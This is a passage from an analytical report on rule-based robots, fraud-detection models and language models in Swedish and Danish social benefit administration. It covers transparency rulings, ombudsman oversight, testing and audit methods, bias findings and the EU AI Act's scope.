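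Danish law exempts internal documents from public access, but the authority must still release relevant facts from them. Udbetaling Danmark released a lot of information but left out some facts because they were wrong. It explained that the official who wrote the assessment had been misinformed, and that an appendix contained correct versions of some of them. It also added the word "can" to several headings that it thought were inaccurate without it.

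Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025) criticised both practices. The wrong facts were in the final assessment, so they were part of the basis for its conclusions about risk. One of the main purposes of the rules is to let the public check what authorities have based their decisions on. That would be impossible if authorities could generally leave out wrong, outdated or imprecise information. The ombudsman also held that people have a right to documents as they are when the request arrives. An authority that thinks a document is misleading can send an explanation with it.

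Wrong information can matter more than correct information. Suppose an assessment concludes that the risk of wrongful decisions is low because an official reads every case the software selects, when officials actually read only half of them. If the authority removes the false sentence, the public sees the reassuring conclusion but cannot know that it rests on a mistake.

The same argument applies to the old rules in Trelleborg's code. They made the files harder to understand, but a person whose application the robot refused in 2018 would need the rules from that year. The right to see a document as it is does not help that person if the authority has overwritten it. Municipalities should therefore keep each version of a program and record the dates when they used it, especially since the Swedish rules on social assistance now change almost every year.

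Udbetaling Danmark had not given the journalist a list of the documents covered by the request, and during the ombudsman's investigation it discovered that it had withheld other information by mistake. The ombudsman found that the authority had made significant errors and recommended that it reopen the case. The authority released the wrong facts in March 2025, a month after the ombudsman's statement and nearly a year after the original request.

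### Reasons for keeping information secret

The most common reasons for secrecy are trade secrets, security and the risk that people will exploit what they learn. All three can be valid, but they seldom justify keeping a whole system secret.

Suppliers might not develop good software if competitors could copy it freely. That concern is fair for a general tool such as UiPath, sold to many customers, but much weaker for the rules that a municipality has added. A rule that subtracts wages from the national norm comes from the law, and a limit on rent comes from local guidelines. The supplier could keep its tool secret while the municipality published those rules, if the contract separated the two.

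*Din kollega har blivit en algoritm* (2023), a guide by the union Akademikerförbundet SSR for its local representatives, argues that public bodies should not hide behind trade secrets, competitive disadvantages or technical jargon. The union also accepts that a model for disclosing algorithms should take account of trade secrets, security and privacy where necessary. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who decides what is necessary. If the municipality decides alone, it has an interest in finding a reason to refuse.

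Security is the easiest of the three to deal with. Udbetaling Danmark withheld server names, file paths and IP addresses because they might help an attacker. The ombudsman chose not to examine this decision, partly because the journalist was unlikely to get the information in the end. People can understand why an authority refused a benefit without these details, so removing them does the public very little harm.

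How much publishing a rule helps people cheat depends on the rule. Suppose Trelleborg's robot passes an application to a caseworker only if the person's expenses have risen by more than 500 kronor since the previous month. Someone who knew this could add 450 kronor every month and be claiming 1,800 kronor too much by the fourth month without triggering a review, so publishing the threshold would make fraud easier. It would not help them much to know that staff check one application in ten at random, because nobody can predict which applications staff will choose. Over four months, staff would have about a 34 per cent chance of checking at least one of the false claims.

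A municipality can publish the rules on who is entitled to what while keeping some details of its checks secret. Applicants need the entitlement rules to know whether a decision is right, and knowing them is not cheating. Someone who takes on more work after reading that a quarter of their wages will not count is doing what the rule was meant to encourage.

Folketingets Ombudsmand applied a similar distinction. Danish law lets an authority withhold information to protect its checks if there is a clear danger that disclosure would cause significant harm. The authority has to assess that danger for the specific information it withholds. Udbetaling Danmark argued, for instance, that some details would reveal what it looked for when checking whether a person was really single. The ombudsman could not reject that assessment, and had accepted the same kind of argument in an earlier case about machine-learning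 models.

But Udbetaling Danmark had first used this argument too broadly. During the investigation it released large parts of an appendix on the tools used for the checks and parts of the main assessment, all of which it had withheld for this reason. An authority's first refusal is therefore not very reliable evidence that disclosure would be harmful, and it helps if someone independent can read the documents.

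### Proposals for open code

Several organisations asked for more openness when the Swedish government prepared the 2022 reform. The mathematics department at Uppsala University wanted the source code of programs that make automated decisions to be open, so that the public could see the algorithms. JO, the union and the local government researchers at Linköping University also saw a need for more insight into how authorities used such programs. Lidingö, a municipality near Stockholm, pointed out that municipalities would have to explain their decision-making in a way nobody had needed before.

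In *med anledning av prop. 2021/22:125 Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner*, Enström and five other Moderate Party members explained their party's unsuccessful demand in parliament for public source code. They supported automated decisions but thought that citizens and journalists should be able to see how software reached a decision, so that people could hold someone responsible.

The Swedish government accepted that people might find it unclear what information a decision was based on, and that this could reduce transparency. But it argued that any further duty to document and disclose should apply to the whole public sector, and therefore did not belong in a bill about municipalities. It referred to a 2018 inquiry that it was still considering four years later. It had also asked four state agencies to develop a "trust model" that public bodies could choose to adopt for automated decisions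 that use AI.

The government's argument for general rules is reasonable, since an applicant needs an explanation whether a municipality or a state agency refused the benefit. But the government let municipalities start automating decisions before those rules existed. A voluntary model is also least likely to influence the municipalities that would rather not explain their systems.

Open code would probably have made less difference in Trelleborg than its supporters hoped, because the court had already ordered the municipality to release the code. It would have mattered more where a supplier owned the program. Still, publishing the code from the start would have saved Ramel an appeal, and knowing that anyone could read it would have given the municipality a good reason to remove personal data first.

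The union argues in its guide that sharing "a pile of program code" is not enough and that people's rights should never depend on whether they can program. It calls for an algorithm ombudsman, whom people could contact when an authority fails to explain an automated system, and for a national model of what an authority has to disclose. It also thinks the state should pay to develop such systems properly, so that municipalities do not each have to solve the same problems alone. That makes sense for a small municipality, which may have nobody who can explain a robot's rules in ordinary language.

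In their introduction to *Algorithmic Rule*, Vinge and Fjaestad argue that digital systems lead authorities to abandon public access in practice, even when no law has changed. The Trelleborg case only partly supports this claim. A court applied access rules from the eighteenth century to a robot and ordered the municipality to release its code, but the rules could not make the code understandable. Vinge and Fjaestad support teaching people more about AI but don't think it can replace the authority's duty to explain.

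Swedish unions also have a way to raise these questions that applicants lack, because employers must negotiate with them before making major changes to the work. Akademikerförbundet SSR counts automation as such a change, and its guide suggests that representatives ask how a member of the public will be able to understand the algorithm. A municipality can address that question much more easily before it buys the system than after an applicant appeals.

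### Finding out which systems exist

People can ask for a program's code or an explanation only if they know the program exists. Kaun wrote to 321 Swedish public agencies to ask where they used automated decisions about individuals. Of these, 213 replied, 84 did not answer in time and 24 could not be reached. Only 15 agencies, or seven per cent of those that replied, said they used automated decision-making, most often robotic process automation or an automated workflow.

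A public register of algorithms would save researchers from sending hundreds of letters, and even a simple list can help. In the Danish dispute, the journalist could ask for Udbetaling Danmark's impact assessment because the authority had already told the data protection agency about its six systems. But the list identified the systems without explaining them, and the journalist needed the ombudsman's help to get the documents.

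A register would be most useful to applicants if it described what each system could decide, whether it could refuse an application, and when the authority had last changed the system's rules. It should include decision-support software, which can determine an outcome even when a caseworker signs the decision. It should also include systems that apply fixed rules, because a register limited to AI might omit many of the systems that affect people on social assistance.

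The authorities would also have to know what to report. Copenhagen's employment administration took a year and a half to work out which of its letters were automated decisions. Trelleborg's staff said the municipality made no fully automated decisions, although the robot handled about a third of the monthly applications by itself. They could therefore have answered no to Kaun's question in good faith.

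A register only helps people who think to look in it, so the municipality should also tell each applicant when software has been involved. According to the union's guide, the Swedish data protection authority holds that when a decision is automatic, the organisation must tell the person, let a human review the decision and give the person a chance to contest it. Borgerrådgiveren, Copenhagen's citizens' adviser, goes further and thinks the duty to inform applies to automated decisions whether or not Article 22 covers them. On that view, an authority would have to tell people about the software even if its lawyers had not settled whether a fixed rule counts as profiling.

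## Who checks the systems after launch

People can learn from a register that a system exists, but somebody also has to keep checking that it follows the law as the law and the software change. Several bodies in Sweden and Denmark can do this. Most can criticise a faulty system but can't order anyone to repair it.

| Body | What usually prompts it to act | What it can examine | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
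| Responsible municipal committee | Its own monitoring, or reports from staff | Everything the municipality holds | Correct decisions, change or stop the software |
| Municipal auditors | The yearly audit, or a known problem | The municipality's files, staff and routines | Criticise and recommend |
| JO | Complaints, earlier criticism, its own choice | Files and explanations from staff | Criticise, propose changes in the law |
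| Danish ombudsman | Complaints, media reports, its own choice | Files and statements from authorities | Criticise, recommend a new decision |
| Data protection authorities | Complaints, reported leaks, their own checks | How a system uses personal data | Order changes or ban the processing |
| National audit offices | Their own choice of topic | Mainly state agencies | Criticise and recommend |
| Copenhagen's citizens' adviser | Complaints, its own choice | The city's letters, files and explanations | Criticise and recommend |

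A Swedish committee has the most direct control, because it can withdraw the software's power to decide. A Danish municipality has less, because it could not switch off KY's automatic cuts by itself.

The data protection authorities have the strongest powers of the outside bodies. They can stop a municipality from using personal data unlawfully, but their remit covers only part of the problem. For example, whether a program should have ignored a quarter of Anna's wages is mainly a question about the Social Services Act.

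Auditors can examine an administration from the inside, as they did in Gothenburg, but their findings depend on what they look for. Danish municipalities' ordinary audits for 2021 included compliance with the 225-hour rule as a separate item. According to Folketingets Ombudsmand, STAR reported that none of the audit reports it received showed a municipality with errors left to correct. BDO's special audit of the same rule still found many kinds of error in 2023. A clean ordinary audit was weak evidence that the KY software worked correctly, because a municipality could repay everyone it knew it owed and still run software that produced new errors.

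Sweden's National Audit Office, Riksrevisionen, audits the state, so municipal robots fall outside its normal work. Its 2020 review of automated decisions (RiR 2020:22) covered parental benefit at the Social Insurance Agency, income tax for private individuals at the Tax Agency, and permits to start learning to drive at the Transport Agency. The office concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient, but that they did not control and follow up the decisions well enough. These are large agencies with their own lawyers and developers, so a small municipality that buys a robot from a consultant will probably find follow-up harder.

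### What the ombudsmen looked at in 2025 and 2026

The Danish ombudsman received a record 7,133 complaints in 2025 and opened 164 investigations on its own initiative, according to Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Beretning 2025* (2026). A complaint can reach the ombudsman only after the authority and any appeal body have dealt with the case. By then, a faulty program may have been making the same mistake for many months.

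The ombudsman writes little about automation in the overview of the year, but stresses that people need to be able to contact an authority as casework becomes more digital, because a conversation can clear up many errors immediately. The ombudsman also set up a contact committee with the municipalities' citizens' advisers, visited ten municipalities and plans to visit about 20 a year. At that rate, visiting the other 88 will take more than four years. The committee may be more useful than the visits for finding software faults, since advisers in different towns could discover that they have received the same strange letter.

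In April 2026, Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman (JO) came across a software fault it was not looking for when it inspected the social services committee in Pajala, a municipality in the far north that it had criticised three times since 2024. JO's *Inspektion av Socialnämnden i Pajala kommun den 14–16 april 2026* (2026) records that many decisions on disability support, and all the examined decisions on care homes for older people, contained a clause that let the committee reconsider them later. The committee's representatives said that the case management system, shared by 14 municipalities, inserted the clause by default.

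This default affected people's rights because it gave the committee a ground for reversing decisions that had gone in their favour. One decision containing the clause gave a 101-year-old woman a place in a care home after a fall. JO criticised the committee for accepting the clause without considering whether each case needed it. The criticism applied only to Pajala, and the other 13 municipalities may well have kept the same setting.

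JO did not report finding this clause in social assistance decisions. It found that the amounts in several of those decisions differed from the amounts in the applications, and that it was often unclear which items the committee had examined. JO did not say whether software contributed to these problems.

The inspectors asked for the ten latest full or partial refusals involving children, the ten latest without children, the ten oldest open cases, and various appeals and home visits. This is a sensible way to look for harsh or slow treatment, but it would probably miss a program that deducted too much of Anna's wages, because her file would show an approved application.

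### What the Danish ombudsman requires of public IT systems

The Danish ombudsman has no special law on software to apply. It has instead worked out what ordinary administrative law requires of an authority that builds or buys a system. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Opgradering af Skatteforvaltningens ESDH-system* (2022), an account of how the tax administration upgraded its case and document system, sets out the steps:

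1. List the types of case and the processes that the system will cover.
2. Work out which rules apply to them, including rules on hearing letters, reasons and discretion, and consider whether parliament should change any of the rules first.
3. Decide how the system will follow those rules in every course that a case might take.
4. Have lawyers available at all the important stages, including when the authority writes the specification and tests the system.
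5. Plan how the system will work with other systems and with manual casework.
6. After launch, check whether it actually supports lawful decisions.

Folketingets Ombudsmand added in the KY case that an authority must normally test a system in the setting where staff will use it. Jens's exemption shows why, since a tester could give KY an end date and a person with no working hours, see it send the right hearing letter, and mark the test as passed. The tester would have found the fault only by asking a job centre what its caseworkers meant by the date. BDO concluded that KY did not meet the ombudsman's general requirements, although KL had described the testing as extensive.

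These requirements came out of a long series of problems. The tax authorities' shared debt collection system, EFI, had so many faults that they eventually closed it after a 2014 ombudsman case. Another tax system, a common account for businesses, went into use in 2013 and failed to charge thousands of companies interest for more than two years. DK Nyt's *It-fejl hos Skat betød manglende renteopkrævninger i to år* reports that some companies may have filed incorrect accounts as a result. The ombudsman criticised the launch and thought the tax authorities had a special duty to tell the companies what the fault meant for them. Other systems had smaller faults. Some gave inadequate reasons for decisions and inadequate appeal instructions, and some had self-service forms that did not let anyone act on another person's behalf.

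The 2022 tax case concerned a system upgrade rather than a failed launch. The upgraded system had more than 9,000 users in seven agencies, and the administration moved over 35 million cases into it. Before choosing it, the administration checked whether the old system followed the law and found that staff could not delete personal data as the data protection rules required. The ombudsman used the case to explain that an upgrade needs much the same legal analysis as a new system, and that the authority should look for existing problems, new legislation and unintended effects elsewhere in the system. The ombudsman did not test whether the upgraded system complied with the law.

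The warnings had limited effect. In *ForvaltIT*, a study of legal problems in digital administration, Motzfeldt notes that one ombudsman wrote to ministries and the municipalities' association about such problems in 2005, and that the next wrote in 2014 that things had not improved. The 2014 letter went to the Finance Ministry after a series of cases in which new systems did not adequately support the law (Folketingets Ombudsmand, *Overholdelse af forvaltningsretlige krav ved indførelse af nye offentlige IT-systemer*, 2014). The first municipality started using KY six years after that letter. Institut for Menneskerettigheder, Denmark's human rights institute, thinks the government and parliament need to make stricter demands on public authorities.

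Motzfeldt, who researches digital administration at the University of Copenhagen, has argued for administrative courts with judges who understand IT. In an interview reported by DK Nyt, she said that critical reports on IT can be overlooked among other reports, whereas a court judgment means "switch off, or fix the system". Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen, then acting employment minister, thought the existing supervision was generally sufficient.

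Motzfeldt is right that an order is harder to ignore than a recommendation. But a court can act only if someone brings a case, with evidence about the program, and Kronblad's case in Gothenburg failed for lack of evidence. The ombudsman ordered nothing in the KY case, yet the investigation seems to have led KOMBIT to send out a workaround. A specialist court would probably be most useful when an authority refuses to accept that its system has a fault.

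### Copenhagen's robots

Copenhagen shows that a large city may know little about its own software. For *Retssikkerhed ved udvikling og brug af robotter i sagsbehandlingen* (2024), the city's citizens' adviser (Borgerrådgiveren) asked all seven city departments which robots and AI systems they used and how they checked the effects on people's rights. A list from August 2022 contained 82 software robots and seven AI systems. One robot worked out whether an unemployed person was entitled to holiday and how many days were left. The AI systems' tasks included sorting incoming mail and assessing the risk that someone would drop out of education.

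Nearly all the systems helped officials make decisions rather than deciding for them. The adviser recommended keeping it that way, because an official can stop an error before it harms anyone, but also warned that busy staff may overlook errors or trust the software too much. This is roughly what happened when officials confirmed KY's proposed cuts.

The departments mostly answered by referring to the city's guidelines, which the adviser found very vague about rights other than data protection. One guideline required the use of a tool that recommends involving experienced caseworkers and the citizens' adviser early in AI projects, but nobody had involved the adviser.

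The most worrying answer came in February 2024, when the departments objected that some robots do not use algorithms and that this affects which laws apply to them. The adviser replied that any program is a sequence of instructions, and that administrative law applies whatever technology an authority uses. Folketingets Ombudsmand had written in an older note that the ordinary rules still apply when computers replace paper. A developer who believes otherwise could leave out a hearing letter, thinking a simple robot does not need one.

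The adviser concluded that there was reason for "serious concern" about whether the city had sufficiently considered people's rights. That conclusion is about the city's controls, since the adviser did not test any individual systems. Some or all of the 82 robots may have worked well, but the city could give little evidence that they did.

The adviser's separate investigation of KY's letters began with an odd phrase, "type of benefit", in a letter to one person. Borgerrådgiveren contacted the benefit office about it in February 2023 and opened a general investigation in March, after discussing it with the chair of the city committee that the adviser must consult. The phrase was a code that KY should have replaced with the name of the person's benefit. Anyone who read the letter could have noticed the mistake, but no official read KY's automated letters before they were sent.

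In the closing letter of April 2025, Borgerrådgiveren recommended that the employment administration regularly review KY's letters for errors. The administration also needed to ask the Danish data protection authority whether Article 22 of the GDPR covered its fully automated decisions. The administration had argued that it did not, because the decisions followed fixed criteria such as age. Borgerrådgiveren thought there should be no doubt about this when the decisions concern people's income, and reminded the administration that it was responsible for the system even though an outside supplier had delivered it.

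### Keeping up with changes in the law

When parliament changes a rule, a program that followed the old rule can become unlawful. Somebody has to notice the change, decide what it means for the program, rewrite the code and test it again. The online form and the letters may need changing too.

Sweden's Social Services Act of 2025 required all of this, even where it did not change the substance of the rules. The right to social assistance moved from chapter 4, section 1 of the old Act to chapter 12, section 1 of the new one. A refusal letter has to state which rules the municipality applied, so every template with the old reference was out of date on 1 July 2025. A robot could have kept calculating every payment correctly while sending people letters that cited a repealed law.

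The activity requirement of July 2026 is harder to program. The software needs data on whether a person has received income support for three months in a row, whether an exemption applies and whether the person took part. If the form has no question about a child under one, for instance, the robot may treat a parent on leave as someone who failed to turn up. A developer in a hurry might use the existing activity-plan field to record participation, which would repeat the mistake with KY's end dates.

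The rules change on 1 January 2027. The old rules continue to apply only if an application arrived before that day and concerns the time before it. The table shows what goes wrong if a developer programs only one of these two conditions.

| Application arrives | Month it covers | Correct rules | Program checks only arrival | Program checks only the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December | December | Old | Correct | Correct |
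| 20 December | January | New | Wrong | Correct |
| 5 January | December | New | Correct | Wrong |
| 5 January | January | New | Correct | Correct |

A tester who tries only the first and last applications will find nothing wrong with either program. If Maria applies for January's support on 20 December, the program that checks only when an application arrives will use the old norm. With the two per cent price rise assumed earlier, she will get 750 kronor too much. She is unlikely to complain, and the municipality normally can't reverse the decision to her disadvantage.

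RPA robots need maintenance even when the law stays the same, because they work through the same screens as a caseworker. If the supplier of the case management system moves a field, the robot may stop. Staff will notice that quickly, but they are much less likely to notice a robot that keeps running on outdated rules.

No Swedish municipality seems to have published an account of how it updated its robot for the 2025 Act, what tests it ran, or whether it switched the robot off during the update. Some may have updated the robot carefully, but an applicant or a politician on the committee has no easy way to find out.

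Denmark can change the rules for all its municipalities at once because they share KY. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but the experts still have to agree on what the law means. In January 2023, KOMBIT told municipal managers that the 225-hour rule was so complex that it had continually required adjustments to KY and clarifications from STAR. KOMBIT later described a series of meetings about the rule with STAR, KL and the national appeals board between mid-2022 and mid-2023. The rule dated from 2016, so the meetings were more an attempt to settle what the software should have done from the start than a response to new legislation.

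A municipality could make maintenance easier to check by keeping a short record of who assessed each change in the law, which rules and letters changed as a result, and which test cases the new version passed. Auditors could read this record without knowing how to program, and they could ask about any legal change missing from it, such as the one on 1 July 2025.

### Complaints, file checks and data analysis

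Authorities can look for faults by reading complaints, checking a sample of files or analysing data on everyone, and each method suits different kinds of fault.

| Fault | Complaints | Random file checks | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard letter contains a meaningless phrase | Good: one reader is enough | Good, if staff read the letters | Poor |
| KY cuts a payment without a decision | Weak: people may not know they should have had one | Good | Good, if the system records decisions |
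| Staff note an exemption in meeting notes but not in the register | Weak | Good | Poor |
| A program deducts too much from wages | Weak | Good, if staff recalculate the amount | Good |
| A program pays too much after a change in the law | Very poor | Good, if staff recalculate the amount | Good |
| A program mishandles a very rare combination of circumstances | Uncertain | Poor | Good, if someone thinks to look |

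Complaints cost little to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, as the phrase in the Copenhagen letter did. Their main weakness in social assistance is that few people complain, but authorities may also be unable to find the complaints they have. When Motzfeldt asked Danish state authorities for complaints about digital systems, most had great difficulty finding them because they filed cases by subject, such as a type of benefit. Some officials had to rely on their own or their colleagues' memories. In several cases private suppliers ran the helplines, and the authorities did not always have access to what callers had said.

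This makes it difficult for an authority to meet its legal duties. Motzfeldt describes a case about shoe insoles in which the ombudsman criticised a municipality for not investigating one person's report that a private supplier was doing poor work. The ombudsman's reasoning also applies to software suppliers, but an authority can't react to a warning that only reaches the supplier's helpline. Adding the name of the software to each complaint would be an easy improvement, because ten complaints about one program would then appear together even if they concerned rent, wages and medicine.

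File checks find faults that applicants don't notice, but the sample has to be large enough. If a fault affects one decision in a hundred, ten randomly chosen files have only about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected case. A hundred files have a 63 per cent chance, and it takes about 300 to reach 95 per cent. The checker also has to recognise the fault, and will probably miss a wrong deduction if they only confirm that the file contains a decision and a signature.

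Data analysis can cover everyone, which is how STAR found the married people who seemed to have lost money while exempt. KOMBIT or the municipalities might have found the cuts made without decisions in a similar way, by searching each month for reduced payments with no matching decision.

But an analysis of registers can find only what staff have entered in them. If a caseworker wrote in the meeting notes that Jens was too ill to work but forgot to enter the exemption, his reduced payment would look correct in STAR's data. BDO's auditors found cases like this because they read the files. For the same reason, a search of the registers would not show that Maria's daughter had stopped going to school.

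The two methods work best together. Staff can read a random sample of files to find out what kinds of fault exist, then search the data for everyone affected by the faults that show up there. Running invented applications through the program before each update goes live works better for rare combinations and for new rules that have not yet affected anyone.

Swedish municipalities already have a good opportunity to do some of this. Trelleborg's staff, for instance, checked every tenth application against the applicant's documents. During these checks, they could also have recalculated the payment by hand to see whether the robot had got it right.

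## Which lessons carry over to machine learning and language models

Trelleborg's robot, KY and Gothenburg's placement program all followed rules that people had written. The lessons from their faults may not apply to learned models, which get their behaviour from data, or to language models, which can read an applicant's own words.

Some of the faults are specific to rule-based systems. A learned model has no close equivalent to a line of code that someone forgot to update, for example. But Jens lost money because a benefit office treated an end date as a judgment about his health, and then treated his silence as agreement. A learned model given the same date and silence would have had no better information. Whether a lesson carries over therefore depends partly on whether the fault lay in the rules themselves or in how people used them.

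### What changes when nobody writes the rule

In a robot, the rule that disregards a quarter of an applicant's wages is a written instruction that people can read. If it handles wages of 4,000 kronor correctly today, it will do so tomorrow. After an update, staff can rerun the same thousand invented applications and compare the amounts down to the krona.

A model trained on past decisions may contain no such instruction. It consists of a large set of numbers, which the training process adjusted until the outputs resembled those decisions. It might deduct 3,000 kronor for nearly everyone in Anna's position, but there would be no written rule to compare with the Act. Staff can test the model, but even if it gets all 1,000 randomly chosen applications right, its true error rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, or 30 wrong decisions a year in an office that makes 10,000. In practice, the difference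 from Trelleborg's robot is smaller, since few people could read its 136,000 lines either.

Rule-based systems and learned models differ more in how they handle unusual cases. Trelleborg's robot should stop when Maria declares 3,000 kronor from her sister, which takes some of a caseworker's time but is safe for Maria. A learned model would normally return an amount anyway, and 9,120 kronor would look no more doubtful than the amount for an ordinary month. Developers can send cases to a caseworker when the model's confidence is low, but a model can assign high confidence to a case unlike anything in its training data. Rule-based systems don't always stop either. KY sent letters to exempt people, and Gothenburg's program sent children across a river, because those cases fitted the rules.

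The training data also matters. In the 2018 survey of Swedish caseworkers, 53 per cent approved the application from the young man who had not applied for jobs. A model trained on these responses to predict the most likely decision would approve every application like his. If the training data came from an office where 47 per cent approved, the model would refuse them all. Either way, similar applications would all get the same decision without any official having decided that they should.

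### The Swedish model that selected parents for checks

The best Nordic evidence on machine-learning models in welfare comes from fraud control, where software selects people for investigation and officials decide about the benefit. Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, used such a model for the benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Its rule-based software approves most claims for the same benefit automatically.

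In November 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains the method. Försäkringskassan refused to release the code, the input variables or recent results. But ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, had examined the model in a 2018 report and released the data behind that report. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random.

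The random cases made the analysis possible because they show how often different groups make mistakes when no model has selected the cases. The table compares the groups.

| Groups compared | Likelihood of selection | Likelihood of selection without having made a mistake | Whose selections were more often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 times higher for women | Over 1.7 times higher | Men's, by 8% |
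| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times higher for foreign background | 2.4 times higher | Foreign background, by 20% |
| Without and with a degree | Over 3.3 times higher without | Over 3 times higher | Without a degree, by 19% |
| Below and above median income | Nearly 3 times higher below | Over 3 times higher | Below the median, by 9% |

The last two columns can both be correct, though they may seem to contradict each other. Suppose there are 10,000 parents in each of two groups, and 2,000 in each have made a mistake. The model selects 100 parents from the first group, 30 of whom had made a mistake, and 40 from the second, 10 of whom had. Its selections are more accurate in the first group, at 30 per cent against 25. But 70 of the 8,000 blameless parents in the first group face an investigation, compared with 30 of the 8,000 in the second. An agency can correctly cite the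 higher accuracy in the first group, and a parent can correctly cite the higher rate of needless investigations there.

The result for women is the hardest to defend. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and its selections of women were less often correct. For the other groups, the agency could argue that its selections were more accurate, though Lighthouse Reports found that each group's share of the investigations was larger than its share of the mistakes.

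The journalists analyzed seven-year-old data and could not combine characteristics to see, for instance, how the model treated women with a foreign background. They also assumed that the model had scored all 977,730 people who applied in 2017. The model selected only about one in 190 of them, so an investigation was unlikely even in the groups it selected most.

ISF had concluded in 2018 that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment. Försäkringskassan rejected this and later designed its own two-step test. A group fails the first step if its share of the people selected is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second, which compares their share of the selections with their share of the mistakes found. Men made up 44 per cent of the random sample, so the model could have selected about three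 and a half women for every man and still passed. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through both steps, only higher education failed the first and every group passed the second, so the test would have given the agency no reason to change anything.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' findings, but said that its models were more accurate than random selection and that being selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, by Lighthouse Reports, states that payments were delayed during investigations and that some parents could not cover basic expenses. The agency's answer resembles Trelleborg's defence of its robot, but is weaker because the harm occurs before a human decides.

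It was also unclear what counted as fraud. In its estimates, the agency counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without checking whether the parent had meant to cheat. In 2022 it investigated 5,520 suspected cases and reported 1,686 to the police. Prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases the following year, of which 249 ended in a conviction or a plea bargain. A model trained on officials' records can't learn to tell fraud from honest mistakes if the officials record both in the same way. KY's end dates caused a similar problem.

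The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) reports that the agency had stopped using the model about a month before replying to IMY in September and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The inquiry probably helped to end the model's use, but it gave other authorities no guidance on whether they could lawfully use a similar one.

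### Udbetaling Danmark's models

Udbetaling Danmark, the benefits authority that withheld facts about its AI systems from a journalist, was reported in 2019 to have up to 60 algorithms for fraud detection and other purposes. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) draws on redacted documents and interviews with the authority's staff to describe four of them.

| Model | Benefit | How it selects people |
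|---|---|---|
| Fictitious employment | Maternity | Looks for claims like about 30 known fraud cases |
| Unusual sickness absence | Sickness benefit | Groups similar patterns of leave and picks out odd ones |
| Really single | Child allowance and pension supplement | Picks out unusual households among people registered as single |
| Model abroad | Mainly pensions and child benefits | Scores the strength of people's ties to other countries |

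The models run after a person starts receiving a benefit. They produce a list of people for investigators at Udbetaling Danmark and in the municipalities, who decide what to do.

"Really single" uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts records as unusual if they end up alone after only a few splits. Its known inputs include income, length of stay in the area, and the home's size and number of rooms. A mother who lives with two children in one room of her cousin's flat might stand out immediately, even though she is single. The model passes unusual cases to a fraud investigator because being unusual is the ground for suspicion, whereas Trelleborg's robot passes an unusual application to a caseworker because it has no rule for it.

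The maternity model has a different weakness, which is that 30 cases are very few to learn from. If six of them involved a company owned by the claimant's family, the true share of such cases among all frauds could easily be anywhere from 8 to 39 per cent.

Amnesty argues that the models risk discriminating against migrants, people with disabilities and people on low incomes, and that "Model abroad" does so directly because it uses citizenship and singles out ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty's criticism is strongest on the use of citizenship. The authority has a legitimate reason to ask whether recipients still live in Denmark, but citizenship is a poor substitute for evidence that someone has moved.

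Nobody knows how much discrimination occurs. Amnesty asked for a joint audit and then for data broken down by group. Udbetaling Danmark refused, partly because it did not hold demographic data alongside the risk scores. Amnesty therefore had information about the models' design but almost none about their results. The Swedish journalists had the opposite problem, and a proper evaluation would need both kinds of information.

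Udbetaling Danmark denied making automated decisions to people's detriment and said that a caseworker reviewed every case before any action. It also rejected Amnesty's view that the models amounted to "social scoring", which EU law prohibits, saying that the checks had a clear purpose and were proportionate. Amnesty International's later *Automating Suspicion* (2026) includes Denmark and Sweden among nine countries where the organization thinks risk profiling has caused harm.

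The models in both countries selected people for checks but did not decide who should receive a benefit. They are good evidence of how learned models flag people as suspicious, but weaker evidence of how such a model would calculate Anna's assistance.

### Language models in casework

A language model could do social services work that no robot can, such as turning a recorded meeting into notes or drafting an investigation for the caseworker to edit and sign. There seems to be no published evaluation of how language models affect social assistance decisions in Sweden or Denmark.

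According to Försäkringskassan's *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen*, a 2026 report by ISF found that the design of the rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and old IT systems all limit further automation of social insurance. A language model could ease the shortage of information, because it can read a landlord's letter or a doctor's note that a robot can't use, but it would not make the rules clearer.

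A model that only drafts text can still influence the outcome of a case, even though a caseworker makes the decision. Suppose Anna explains at a meeting that she stopped applying for jobs on the 3rd, when her mother went into hospital, and started again on the 24th. The model summarizes this as "did not apply for jobs because of family circumstances", which is true but leaves out the dates and the hospital. Those details would help a caseworker decide whether her reason was acceptable, but another official who decides the case a week later from the written investigation would not see them.

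A municipality could test for this cheaply by giving some caseworkers the recording of a mock meeting and others only the model's draft, then comparing their decisions. Measuring how many minutes the model saves is easier but would not reveal the problem.

### Benefit decisions under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, such as social assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

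These requirements may not apply to a robot like Trelleborg's, because it may not count as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains that the Act applies only to systems that fit its definition. The definition covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, the definition excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people.

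The boundary of the Act's definition of AI is not very clear. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) argues that the guidelines have no obvious logic and magnify a contradiction already in the Act. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists expert and knowledge-based systems, many of which use rules written by people, among the types of AI that inspection bodies may assess. Still, a robot that copies figures and subtracts wages from the norm is probably outside the definition, and so is most of what KY did under the 225-hour rule. If so, the Act would not have covered the wrongful Danish cuts.

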